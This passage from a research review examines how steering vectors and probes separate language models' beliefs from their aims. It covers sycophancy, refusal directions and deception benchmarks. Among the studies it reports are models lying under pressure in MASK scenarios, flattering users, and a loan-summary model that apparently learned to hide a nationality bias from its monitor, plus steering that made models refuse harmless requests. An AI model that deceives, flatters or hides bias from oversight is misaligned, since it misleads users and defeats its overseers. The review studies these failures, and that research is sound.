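| An investor asks, "Should I bet against the café at even money?" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The belief vector should change every answer in the table and the odds the assistant accepts. At a probability of 0.3, a bet on the café has to offer a gain of more than 2.33 points for each point risked, but at 0.6 anything above 0.67 is enough. Steering the wish to please should change only what the assistant tells the owner.

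The investor's question is especially useful because a higher forecast should make the assistant more discouraging, while a vector that made it cheerful about everything would make it more encouraging. A wish to please everyone, not just the owner, is harder to spot because the investor presumably hopes to hear "yes". To test for this, researchers could offer the investor bad odds, such as risking four points to win one. At a 0.3 chance of success, that bet loses half a point on average, so an honest assistant should advise against it and a flatterer might not.

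One successful steering vector would not show that belief and desire are separate. Suppose a single state of optimism drives both the private forecast and the praise, but the praise responds to a push of 1 while the forecast needs a push of 3. A push of 2 would then raise the praise and leave the forecast at 0.3, just as a separate wish to please would. But this single state could not raise the forecast without flattery, that is, without a gap between the first two rows of the table, so a double dissociation needs both interventions.

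### Judging harm and refusing to help

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) try to separate a model's judgement that a request is harmful from its tendency to refuse. They report a possible case of belief separating from aim in several Llama and Qwen models.

An assistant's prompt contains a few formatting tokens after the user's last word. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and again at the last token of the whole prompt. They were most interested in the model's mistakes, where it refused a harmless request or accepted a harmful one. The activations for an accepted harmful request resembled those for other harmful requests at the earlier token, but those for other accepted requests at the later one.

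This suggests that the model first judges the harm and then chooses a response. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the later activations could also represent harm, if the model had misjudged these requests by that point. They used steering to decide between the two explanations.

They built a harmfulness direction from the earlier token and a refusal direction from the later one. In Llama 2, the two have a similarity of only about 0.1, so they are almost perpendicular. Steering along either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. To tell the directions apart, the researchers described a request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The slides by Zhao and colleagues give these results for typical requests:

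| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless, such as making a cake | "No" | "Certainly" | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (with the direction reversed) | "No" |

The harmfulness direction behaves much like a belief. Steering along it changes both the model's answers about harm and whether the model helps, as we would expect if the model already tends to avoid harm. A vector that only made the word "Certainly" more likely would not cause refusals.

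The evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement is weaker. For the cake, "No" is the correct answer, so the model would give it if its judgement had not changed, but also if the vector pushed it towards "No". The result for the harmful request suggests that the vector does push towards "No", since a stronger tendency to refuse presumably didn't make the model judge the request safe. A fairer test would ask for neutral labels, such as "blue" for harmful and "green" for harmless.

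In the LessWrong discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a commenter objected that answering "No" to a question is not refusing, because a real refusal means declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by directly eliciting words that the model learned to use in refusals. If so, it is closer to a verbal habit than to a desire. Researchers could test this by telling the model that a task will go ahead unless it replies "Yes, cancel it." A desire not to help should produce whatever reply the model thinks will stop the task, in this case "Yes", while a habit of refusing should still produce "No" or "Sorry".

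### Making a model more truthful

An early attempt to steer models towards the truth leaves a similar question open. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, worked with LLaMA 7B and related models, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a probe on each attention head to tell true answers from false ones, and the best was 83.3% accurate. They then chose the heads with the most accurate probes and changed each one's output z to

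z + ασθ,

where θ is the truthful direction for that head and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it. Scaling by σ keeps the push in proportion to how much the activations normally vary. The researchers applied it at every token of the answer. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

This may have changed what the model believed, or only what it said. Li and colleagues describe the problem as a gap between "knowing" and "telling". In LLaMA 7B, probes were 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. That figure probably exaggerates the gap, because a probe only has to classify an answer someone else has written, and guessing would get half of them right.

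A better argument is that the same vectors improved answers to many unrelated questions. The vectors could not contain the facts needed for each question, so the model must already have had that information. It is therefore more likely that the vectors changed which answers the model would give than that they gave it new beliefs.

The improvement doesn't show that the model wanted to mislead anyone before the intervention. LLaMA learned from text that contains both myths and corrections, and the vectors may have made it write more like a careful author. Part of the improvement could also come from caution. Li and colleagues found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness, and a model that answers "I have no comment" to every question never says anything false. They make no claim about how the intervention works inside the model.

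More recent results also suggest that truth directions mostly act on knowledge a model already has. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log of the ratio of its probability for a right answer to its probability for a wrong one. Directions for particular kinds of truth raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio itself by about 5%. The effect was about twice as large on questions where the model was already very confident of the right answer, and minimal where it favoured the wrong one. The general truth direction was better at detecting many kinds of falsehood, but steering with it lowered the log ratio by 0.07.

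### Whether the right answer survives

Sycophancy allows a more direct test, because researchers can choose questions a model answers correctly and examine its internal state when a user disagrees. If the model gives in but still represents the correct answer internally, its belief probably hasn't changed.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found little sign that a model settles on the right answer internally before agreeing with a user's wrong one. The study gave seven models multiple-choice questions after a user had endorsed a wrong option, with a statement like "I believe the right answer is B". On average, the models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time. The researchers then examined Llama 3.1 8B with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations at an earlier layer to estimate what the model would answer if it stopped there.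 A preference for the right answer emerged at around layers 16 to 19 when the user gave no opinion, but no strong preference for it formed at any layer when the user endorsed a wrong option.

Replacing the activations at layer 32 with those from the same question asked without an opinion reduced Llama's agreement by 36%. But layer 32 is the model's last layer, so this is close to replacing the answer itself.

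The logit lens also misses information that is not yet in the form of an answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, therefore copied activations from a run without an opinion into a run with one, a layer at a time. They measured how much of the original answer each copy restored:

recovery = (Δ_copied − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion),

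where Δ is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the user's answer. If Δ is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after copying, the recovery is 3/6, or one half.

In Llama 3.1 8B, copying began to help at around layer 12. For comparison, the researchers swapped the letters of two options without adding an opinion, which also changes the letter the model should give. In that case, copying made no difference until layer 17, where the model apparently retrieves its answer. The user's opinion therefore takes effect several layers before the model retrieves its answer, and influences what it retrieves. This looks more like the effect of a leading question than like a model finding the right answer and then replacing it.

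A small set of early attention heads carries the user's opinion in Llama. Removing them eliminated most of the sycophancy with little effect on accuracy. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the user described an answer instead of naming it, for example "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen.

A different mechanism appeared when the user offered no alternative and only asked, "Are you sure?" Several of the heads involved encoded the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues think these heads suppress it. Here the correct answer survives in some form. But the model had given that answer earlier in the conversation, so the heads may encode what the model said, whether or not it still believes it.

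Pandey (2026) argues for the opposite conclusion from Wang and colleagues in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*. Pandey ranked the attention heads in twelve open models by how differently they responded to true and false statements, then by how differently they responded to users with right and wrong opinions. Typically, about two thirds of the top heads were the same in both rankings. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised how often it agreed with false opinions from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements on their own went from 69% to 70%.

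This is half of a double dissociation, since the intervention changed deference but not factual judgement. It is good evidence that the heads help Gemma resist a mistaken user, but weaker evidence for the title's claim that models know they are wrong when they agree. Gemma normally rejected most of the false opinions, so the signal Pandey found may come mainly from cases in which it disagreed with the user. In Qwen3 8B, factual accuracy stayed at 50% after the same intervention, but that is no better than guessing, so there may have been little factual ability for the intervention to reduce.

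Pandey's results may be compatible with those of Chen and colleagues. One set of heads could register what the user believes while another registers that the belief is false. To find out whether the second signal remains when a model agrees with the user anyway, researchers would have to look only at those cases.

*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) measured how far a model is giving in to the user. It used probes on the activations of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, to predict the relative probability of the right answer and the user's answer after each sentence of that thinking. The best predictions explained 74% of the variation. But in another model, classifiers given only the written text did better than the probes. Even a perfect prediction of which way a model is leaning would not show whether its belief is changing or only its answer.

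### Flattery or too much trust

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that when a model adopts a user's false claim, it is mostly treating the claim as evidence and giving it too much weight. If so, sycophancy may not involve a wish to please at all. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. All four models followed false claims from other sources as well as from users, and they followed credible sources more often. When a user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their minds usually sided with the source.

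The researchers also varied the audience, telling the models either that the user would see their answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim swayed the models about equally in both cases. This is evidence against the models wanting the user's approval in that conversation, but training could have left them with a habit of agreeing that persists when the user isn't watching, as a rat may keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. In both cases, the researchers told the models that only factual correctness would affect their score, which could have weakened any wish to please.

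To look for a shared mechanism, Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each weight w, they estimated how much removing it would increase the model's loss L, a measure of how unlikely it finds a given response. The estimate is

−w · ∂L/∂w.

They averaged this over sycophantic responses and removed the weights with the highest values, after protecting those that mattered most for ordinary answers. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities. But they became less willing to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools, even when the corrections were right.

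When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85%. So the two behaviours seem to depend on some of the same weights, but far from all of them.

On this account, sycophancy about facts is largely a fault in how a model forms beliefs. The evidence that this applies to the café assistant is much less clear. The assistant praises a user's own work, which Shapira and colleagues call feedback sycophancy, and they found no consistent evidence that this kind depends on the same mechanism. A hopeful owner also gives very little evidence that a plan is sound, so excessive trust explains the praise less naturally.

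### Persona vectors

Some researchers steer whole character traits with persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction for a trait such as cruelty, humour or sycophancy, usually built by comparing a model's activations when it displays the trait and when it does not. Runjin Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that steering with these vectors can control sycophancy.

A persona vector is a poor tool for separating beliefs from desires, because the trait it represents may include both. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines a sycophantic model as one that focuses on "telling users what they want to hear", which is an aim. But the definition also covers a model that "adapts its views" to match the user's, which sounds like a change of belief. Steering with a vector built from this definition could therefore reduce flattery by changing either the model's aim or its beliefs.

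Vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, can reduce sycophancy almost as much as a vector built specifically from sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares the two approaches and reports that selected roles had 68% of the specific vector's effect in a Gemma model and 98% in a Qwen model. The sceptic and judge vectors caused no errors on 16 factual questions, but that is too few to rule out a modest loss of accuracy. A sceptic might resist users because it doubts their claims or because it doesn't mind disappointing them, and either attitude should reduce sycophancy.

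### When steering misleads

A steering vector meant to change one behaviour often changes others. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, prompts and steering vectors that made models less sycophantic also made them less responsive to reliable sources. An experimenter who tested only mistaken users would have seen only the improvement. The arithmetic examples in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* show why users who are right should be tested too. A model should reject a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5, but if it also answers 5 when the user says 6, it is disagreeing whether or not the user is right.

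Strong steering can also push activations into a range they never reach naturally. Suppose readings along a direction normally lie between −3 and 3, and a later part of the network switches on only above 6. Adding 8 to a reading of 0 will switch that part on and may change the model's behaviour a lot, even though it plays no role in ordinary conversations. The experiment would show what the network can be made to do, but not why it flatters café owners. Testing several strengths, including small ones, helps reveal this problem.

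A steering vector may also just make a particular output word more likely. Zhao and colleagues' refusal direction seems to favour "No" whatever the question. If every test question were "Is the plan sound?", a vector that favours "yes" could easily be mistaken for one that changes a belief. Questions such as the investor's, for which a higher forecast should lead to a "no", guard against this.

Even without these problems, steering is unreliable. Shapira and colleagues found that steering vectors carried over to new questions and new kinds of pressure less reliably than removing weights did. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces much of the trouble to averaging. Each pair of training examples gives its own difference d between activations with and without the target behaviour, and v is the average of these differences. Steering works better when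 the individual differences point the same way as v, as measured by

agreement = average of cos(d, v).

If two pairs give differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0). Its cosine similarity with each difference is only 0.32, so it describes neither well. Steering also works better when activations with and without the behaviour are clearly separated along v. Variation in the size of the differences matters much less.

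A failure to steer is weak evidence that a model lacks a state. The preference vector controlled Gemma's choices but barely changed Qwen's, even though the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's. If the café assistant represented its wish to please differently with business owners and with patients, a vector averaged over both might not steer it with either group, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the wish was absent.

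## Agents in simple worlds where the facts are known

Even a good reading of the assistant's forecast is hard to check because nobody knows for certain whether a café plan is sound. In mazes and other grid worlds, researchers know where everything is and can compute the best move from every square. Suppose the exit is to the north but an agent walks east into a wall. It may have represented the wall as a gap, which is a false belief. It may have favoured something to the east, such as a key it didn't need. Or it may have represented the wall correctly and favoured the exit, but failed to act accordingly.

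Researchers can know the layout and still not know what the agent wants. They know only what was rewarded in training or requested in the prompt, and the agent may have picked up a different aim.

### Cheese in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so seeking cheese and heading for the corner earned the same reward. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes towards the corner.

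In mazes where the two routes diverged, the network reached the cheese 71% of the time, and three distances predicted with 82% accuracy whether it would. It was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was closer in a straight line, even for the same number of steps.

A layer halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. Eleven of them have high values where the cheese is. When the researchers raised a single number in one of these channels, out of 32,768 in the layer, the network often went to the matching spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit was less effective at redirecting the network than moving the cheese itself, so the network probably tracks cheese in other ways too.

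Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but the channels record where the cheese is. Richens and colleagues describe the usual test for a representation of the world, which is to edit it and see whether the agent acts as if the world had changed. The cheese channels largely pass this test. An agent that wants cheese will go wherever it believes the cheese is, so changing that belief is enough to redirect it.

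The researchers also built a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the network much less likely to seek cheese, as if it no longer wanted cheese. But the effect was often the same as hiding the cheese. The vector also worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position, whereas a vector that reduced the desire for cheese should work wherever the cheese is.

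A second vector is a better candidate for a desire. The researchers opened a path to the extreme top-right corner of a maze, then subtracted the network's activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector drew the network towards the corner, and they suggest that it raises the "priority" of going there. However, the two mazes differ in layout, so the vector might instead represent an open route. Subtracting it did not make the network avoid the corner. The study therefore found a representation of where the cheese is, but no clear representation of how much the network wants it.

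### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve, and planning ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that had learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of how moves change the board.

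Linear probes could decode the network's plan square by square, including the direction it would next push a box off each square. The plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they improved when the network had extra time before moving.

The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' vectors to make the network represent the long route as its plan. When they did this at the last layer, the network took the long route in 98.8% of levels where the choice concerned its own path and 80.6% where it concerned a box's path. With random vectors of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. A trial counted as a success only if the network still solved the level, so the edits changed its route without changing its goal. But Bush and colleagues were looking for plans, and did not identify a separate representation of the goal.

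*Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced the mechanism in a network of the same design. Eight of its 96 channels mark where things are, mainly the targets, and another 59 hold the planned paths. The network's weights extend each path a few squares at a time and stop it at walls, so the weights contain part of a model of what each move leads to.

The path channels also largely serve as a value function. Targets raise the activations along a path, dead ends lower them, and the direction with the strongest activation suppresses the others. A high activation for "push this box right" therefore represents both the network's plan to make that move and how good the move is. The network represents its map separately from these plans and values.

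One of the network's preferences doesn't appear in those numbers. Training penalized the network 0.1 points per step, so it should value short paths more than long ones. It does usually take the shorter path, but the activations along that path are no stronger. The network extends both paths at the same speed and takes the shorter one because it connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer path. A researcher who read only the path values would wrongly conclude that the network had no preference about length.

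### Value and goal signals in larger models

Language models can also learn from rewards described in a prompt. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3 70B make two left-or-right choices in a row, many times over, to earn points. They found features that tracked the value of each action, and others that tracked the error

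δ = r + γ · (value of the best next action) − (value expected beforehand),

where r is the reward just received and γ discounts later rewards. A positive δ means that things are going better than expected. When the researchers switched off the feature that best matched δ, Llama's choices became noticeably worse.

In some runs, the researchers changed the rewards partway through, and in others they changed where each choice led. The feature's activation jumped after both kinds of change, so it could indicate that an estimate needed revising, but not whether the map or the rewards had changed. Llama also learned a map of connected points in another task, which had no rewards. Nobody edited the map and the values separately within one task, so these experiments don't show that the two are independent.

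*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of robot models that follow instructions, looked for goals more directly. It reports that activations at one layer identified with 72% accuracy which of four tasks a robot was doing. The activations most informative about the task barely overlapped with those that most affected movement. But replacing the most informative activations with ones from another task didn't disrupt the robot's current task, so the robot may not have been using them to select its goal.

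### A language model's map of a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b grids written as text and asked it to reach a goal square. They trained a small neural network to read from the model's activations whether each square held a wall, the agent, the goal or nothing. The network was right about 70% of the time. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions, but spread its predictions for them over neighbouring squares.

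The researchers then checked the model's moves against this decoded map and found that, on average, 82.5% were optimal for it. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map, which suggests that many errors came from a faulty map rather than a different aim.

About 87% of the moves were optimal on the real grid, which is a problem for this reading. If the decoded map accurately recorded the model's beliefs, it should predict the moves at least as well as the true layout does. Arghal and colleagues got a better fit by allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but that also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

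The decoded map includes the goal only as a label on a square, which is a belief about the grid that an agent with no interest in reaching the square could also hold. A test with a useless key shows why the difference between believing and wanting matters. After the researchers removed the door that the key opened, the model still collected the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. The model may have wanted the key, perhaps because keys usually mean progress in games, or it may have believed that it might need one. The map could not show which, because the probe had no category for keys.

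Editing the activations did not settle the question either. Changing them at a single layer had no effect on the model's moves, which changed only when the researchers replaced activations at every layer.

### The belief–action gap

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same model but estimated its values as well as its beliefs. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal in a 9 × 9 grid. At each step it received the whole grid, reasoned in writing and chose one of four directions. The researchers analysed 200 runs containing 3,194 decisions. For comparison, they also made the model choose immediately, without reasoning.

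The researchers estimated the model's beliefs with three probes, one for the agent's position, one for whether it had the key and one for whether the door was open. Together, the probes gave a probability b(s) for each possible state s. The researchers inferred the model's values from its moves, using inverse reinforcement learning.

Let Q(s, a) be the value of the state that action a leads to from s. The expected regret of the chosen action c is

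regret = Σ b(s) · [max Q(s, a) − Q(s, c)],

where the maximum is over the four actions. Okcu and colleagues split this into two parts:

R = max Σ b(s) · Q(s, a) − Σ b(s) · Q(s, c)

I = Σ b(s) · max Q(s, a) − max Σ b(s) · Q(s, a)

R, the belief–action gap, is how much worse the agent's chosen action is than the best action given its beliefs. I, the value of perfect information, is how much the agent could gain by learning the true state before acting.

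Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it is in state A and 0.4 that it is in state B.

| | Value in A | Value in B | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go left | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Go right | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Learn the state, then choose | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent goes right, so its regret is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Going left would have been better by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so R is 0.2. The remaining 0.4 is I, which no choice could have avoided without more information. If the agent had gone left, its regret would have been 0.4 and R would have been zero.

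These are the averages for gpt-oss-20b:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |

Reasoning reduced the gap by about 43%, although the decoded beliefs became less certain. The gap also fell, from 0.514 to 0.288, among the 2,465 decisions where every probe identified the state correctly. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

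The rise in I may be due more to the probes than to the model. The position probe's accuracy on states outside its training data fell from 34.8% before reasoning to 13.1% after. But when the researchers asked the model directly which neighbouring squares were blocked in 15 states, its answers were all correct, while the probes made mistakes. The model may represent its position in a form that the probes read poorly.

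### Where the values came from

The values are a bigger problem, because the researchers inferred them from the moves they were meant to explain. They assumed that the model chooses action a in state s with probability

P(a | s) = e^Q(s, a) / Σ e^Q(s, a′),

where the sum is over all four actions. An action worth 1 more than another is then about 2.7 times as likely.

This again assumes that the model is rational, which behaviour alone can't justify. The fit also assumes that the model knows its position. If the model regularly mistook one corridor for another and turned left, that false belief would tend to appear in the fit as a preference for whatever was on the left.

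The rule also creates some gap between belief and action. Given two options worth 1 and 0, an agent that knows exactly where it is and follows the rule perfectly will choose the worse one 27% of the time, so its average R is 0.27. This is almost the same as the figure for gpt-oss-20b after reasoning, so part of the measured gap may be ordinary randomness.

The values also did not predict the model's choices well. On states left out of the fitting, they predicted 29.2% of its moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. In a related experiment with four rooms, fitting values to optimal moves instead of the model's own moves raised accuracy from 45.4% to 96.0%, so the activations evidently contained enough information to rank the moves well. But optimal moves should also be easier to fit, because they are more regular than the choices of a model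 that picks partly at random.

Okcu and colleagues found a way to score states that partly matches the model's behaviour. There is no evidence yet that the model uses those scores, so the researchers have not found a goal separate from the map.

### Knowing about the wall and hitting it

Some evidence that gpt-oss-20b fails to act on its beliefs doesn't depend on the fitted values. In three decisions, it moved into a wall even though it correctly reported the wall when asked separately. No obvious goal would explain these moves. But three cases are very few, and the question may have made the model check a square it had overlooked when choosing.

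The researchers also tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned. The preference often changed at first, then typically settled about halfway through the written reasoning. The changes rarely coincided with the model correcting a mistake about the grid. Across 682 changes of preferred move, the accuracy of any of the model's six reports about the grid changed only 14 times. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six reports stayed correct. The reports covered only neighbouring walls, the key and the door, so the model could still have been wrong about the rest of the route.

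Changing the model's written reasoning often changed its move. The researchers added a sentence saying that, on another look at the grid, the model's second choice was correct. When the model had given its original move a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the suggested one. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, it switched 62.5% of the time. Adding a neutral sentence instead changed its preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

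Editing the activations had much less effect than adding the sentence, even at a point where the activations showed how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases. The added sentence's larger effect doesn't separate belief from desire, because the sentence might have changed what the model believed about the grid or just acted as an instruction to make a particular move.

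### Stating the costs

Researchers can avoid having to estimate an agent's values by telling it what each result costs. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models manage an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Hidden problems, such as a blocked port or a failing supplier, produced noisy warning signs. With each order, the model had to write down what it thought was happening.

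Deb and Krishnan compared the models with two automatic policies. One ignored the warning signs and scored 0. The other updated its probabilities exactly, using the same weekly information as the models, and scored 1, though it also had the true odds of each problem, while the models had only rough odds. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 all identified 84 to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but their scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23, and two scored below the policy that ignored the signs.

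*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) had earlier found a similar "knowing–doing gap" in simpler games, where a player repeatedly picks among options with unknown payouts. It compared the option a model's written calculations favoured with the one the model picked. According to Deb and Krishnan, the calculations were right for 87% of decisions, but models still picked the best option they had already tried instead of the better one they had just identified.

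In *STOCKTAKE*, a model can name a problem correctly and still have the wrong credence about it. For example, it might recognise that the port is congested but expect the congestion to clear sooner than it will. In scenarios with long-lasting problems, 34 to 43% of the weeks that a model had diagnosed correctly still ended with empty shelves. Deb and Krishnan treat this as a failure to act, but note that the problems models notice tend to be the severe ones.

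The two lowest-scoring models ran out of stock least often in those weeks. They seem to have spent too much on protection, which could reflect a preference. Flying in an extra unit costs $15, and missing a sale costs $20. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the importer will need the unit, and that it is worthless otherwise. Flying it in saves $10 on average, so it isn't worth the $15. A model that puts the chance at 80% will still buy it, because it expects to save $16. A model that believes the true 50% but treats a missed sale as costing $40 will also buy it. Both models would place the same order, and both could correctly write that the port is blocked.

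## Telling an honest mistake from a different aim

Suppose the café assistant tells an owner "Your plan is sound" when the plan is weak. The reply is deceptive only if the assistant believes the plan isn't sound and aims to mislead the owner. The conversation shows what the assistant said but not what it believed or aimed to do, so several explanations fit.

| What the assistant believes | What it is aiming at | What the reply amounts to |
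| --- | --- | --- |
| The plan is sound | Informing the owner | An honest mistake |
| The plan is weak | Pleasing the owner by making them think it is sound | A lie |
| The plan is weak | Playing a supportive mentor, as the owner asked | Role play |
| The plan is sound | Getting the owner to borrow from a lender it favours | A hidden aim, pursued with a sincere statement |

Suppose a tool could perfectly detect when the assistant says something it believes is false. It would flag the role play as well as the lie, and it would miss the assistant that is working for the lender.

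### Two unknowns out of three

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind describe belief, desire and action as a triad in which knowing any two often allows a good guess at the third. This works fairly well for animals, because biologists know roughly what animals want, such as food, safety and mates, and can infer beliefs from the animals' actions. Nobody is sure what drives a language model, if anything does, and its beliefs can change with the prompt, so an observer knows only its actions.

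People's actions often show whether they believe what they say. A shopkeeper who swears the milk is fresh but won't drink it shows that he doesn't believe his own claim. A chatbot's only actions are more words, so if it calls a plan sound in one conversation and weak in another, it isn't obvious which statement shows its belief. Smith and colleagues expect better evidence from agents that use tools, since a coding agent's actions can contradict what it reports.

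Misleading behaviour also doesn't require an aim to mislead. A stick insect fools birds with the shape of its body. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs to go out, only because whining has led to playtime before. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. Only the bluff is what Smith and colleagues call strategic deception, which means trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. One way to test the dog is to see whether it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it does, it has probably just learned a routine.

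The same doubt arises for a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and decided on the loan. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but it penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. It may have been hiding its bias from the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of criticising some nationalities without representing why. Because the training was so narrow, Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, but they say finding out would take further investigation.

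### Stories and changed beliefs

Researchers often get models to lie by putting them in a story. In one prompt, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. There has been an incident that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but it also described its own "ramrod straight" posture and steady voice. It seems to have been writing fiction, much as a novelist can write dialogue for a liar without lying to her readers. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be likely to write prompts like this, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications.

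A prompt can also change what a model believes, which would turn an apparent lie into an honest error. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and it then identified itself as Qwen. To test whether it was pretending, they told it, "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" This almost always restored Gemini's usual identity after stories like the one about the President. It didn't work after the Qwen prompt, and the researchers had to question the model at length or show it strong evidence before it identified itself as Gemini. The line did work when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen" instead.

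Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself. They reject the explanation that Gemini was just obeying its instructions, because "pretend" is an instruction too. This is decent evidence but not decisive, since a model that was only obeying might reasonably treat "stop roleplaying" as irrelevant to an identity that its instructions had stated as a fact.

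### Separating honesty from accuracy

Many tests of "honesty" ask factual questions and mark the answers, so a model that knows more looks more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by comparing the truth T, the model's belief B, and the statement S it makes under pressure. The model is accurate if B = T, and it lies if S ≠ B.

For example, the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. Suppose a model gives that figure when asked directly, but writes 4% in a press release for a politician. That model is accurate but dishonest, whereas one that gives 9% both times is honest but inaccurate.

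The researchers find the model's belief (B) by asking a neutral question three times, plus two related questions for yes-or-no matters. If the answers conflict, the researchers record that the model has no belief and don't count a lie. They find the model's statement (S) with a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false. Another language model then converts each answer into a definite value so a program can compare them.

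Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across a set of 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60).

MASK measures what a model believes but not what it aims to do. Ren and colleagues include an intent to mislead in their definition of lying, but they build it into the scenarios, such as the prompt about the President, and don't check for it in the model. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, in a way meant to take it out of its role, and its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. If the prompts had changed the model's beliefs, it should not have reported lying, so this result counts against that explanation. It doesn't count against role play, because a model that had been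 playing a role would also report, once out of it, that its statements were false.

The benchmark can also miss lies, because it checks only one claim per scenario. In an example from Smith and colleagues, a church's assistant admits that staff know about a rodent problem, then invents the detail that the rodents stay well away from the sanctuary. MASK checks only the claim about what staff know.

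Ren and colleagues studied desire in a separate experiment. They fitted utilities to models' choices, using the method from *Utility Engineering*, and calculated how much more each model favoured honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet, than dishonest ones. Models with a stronger preference for honest outcomes lied less. We would expect this if lying depends on what a model wants, but training a model to be honest would probably strengthen the preference and reduce lying anyway.

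### What deception probes detect

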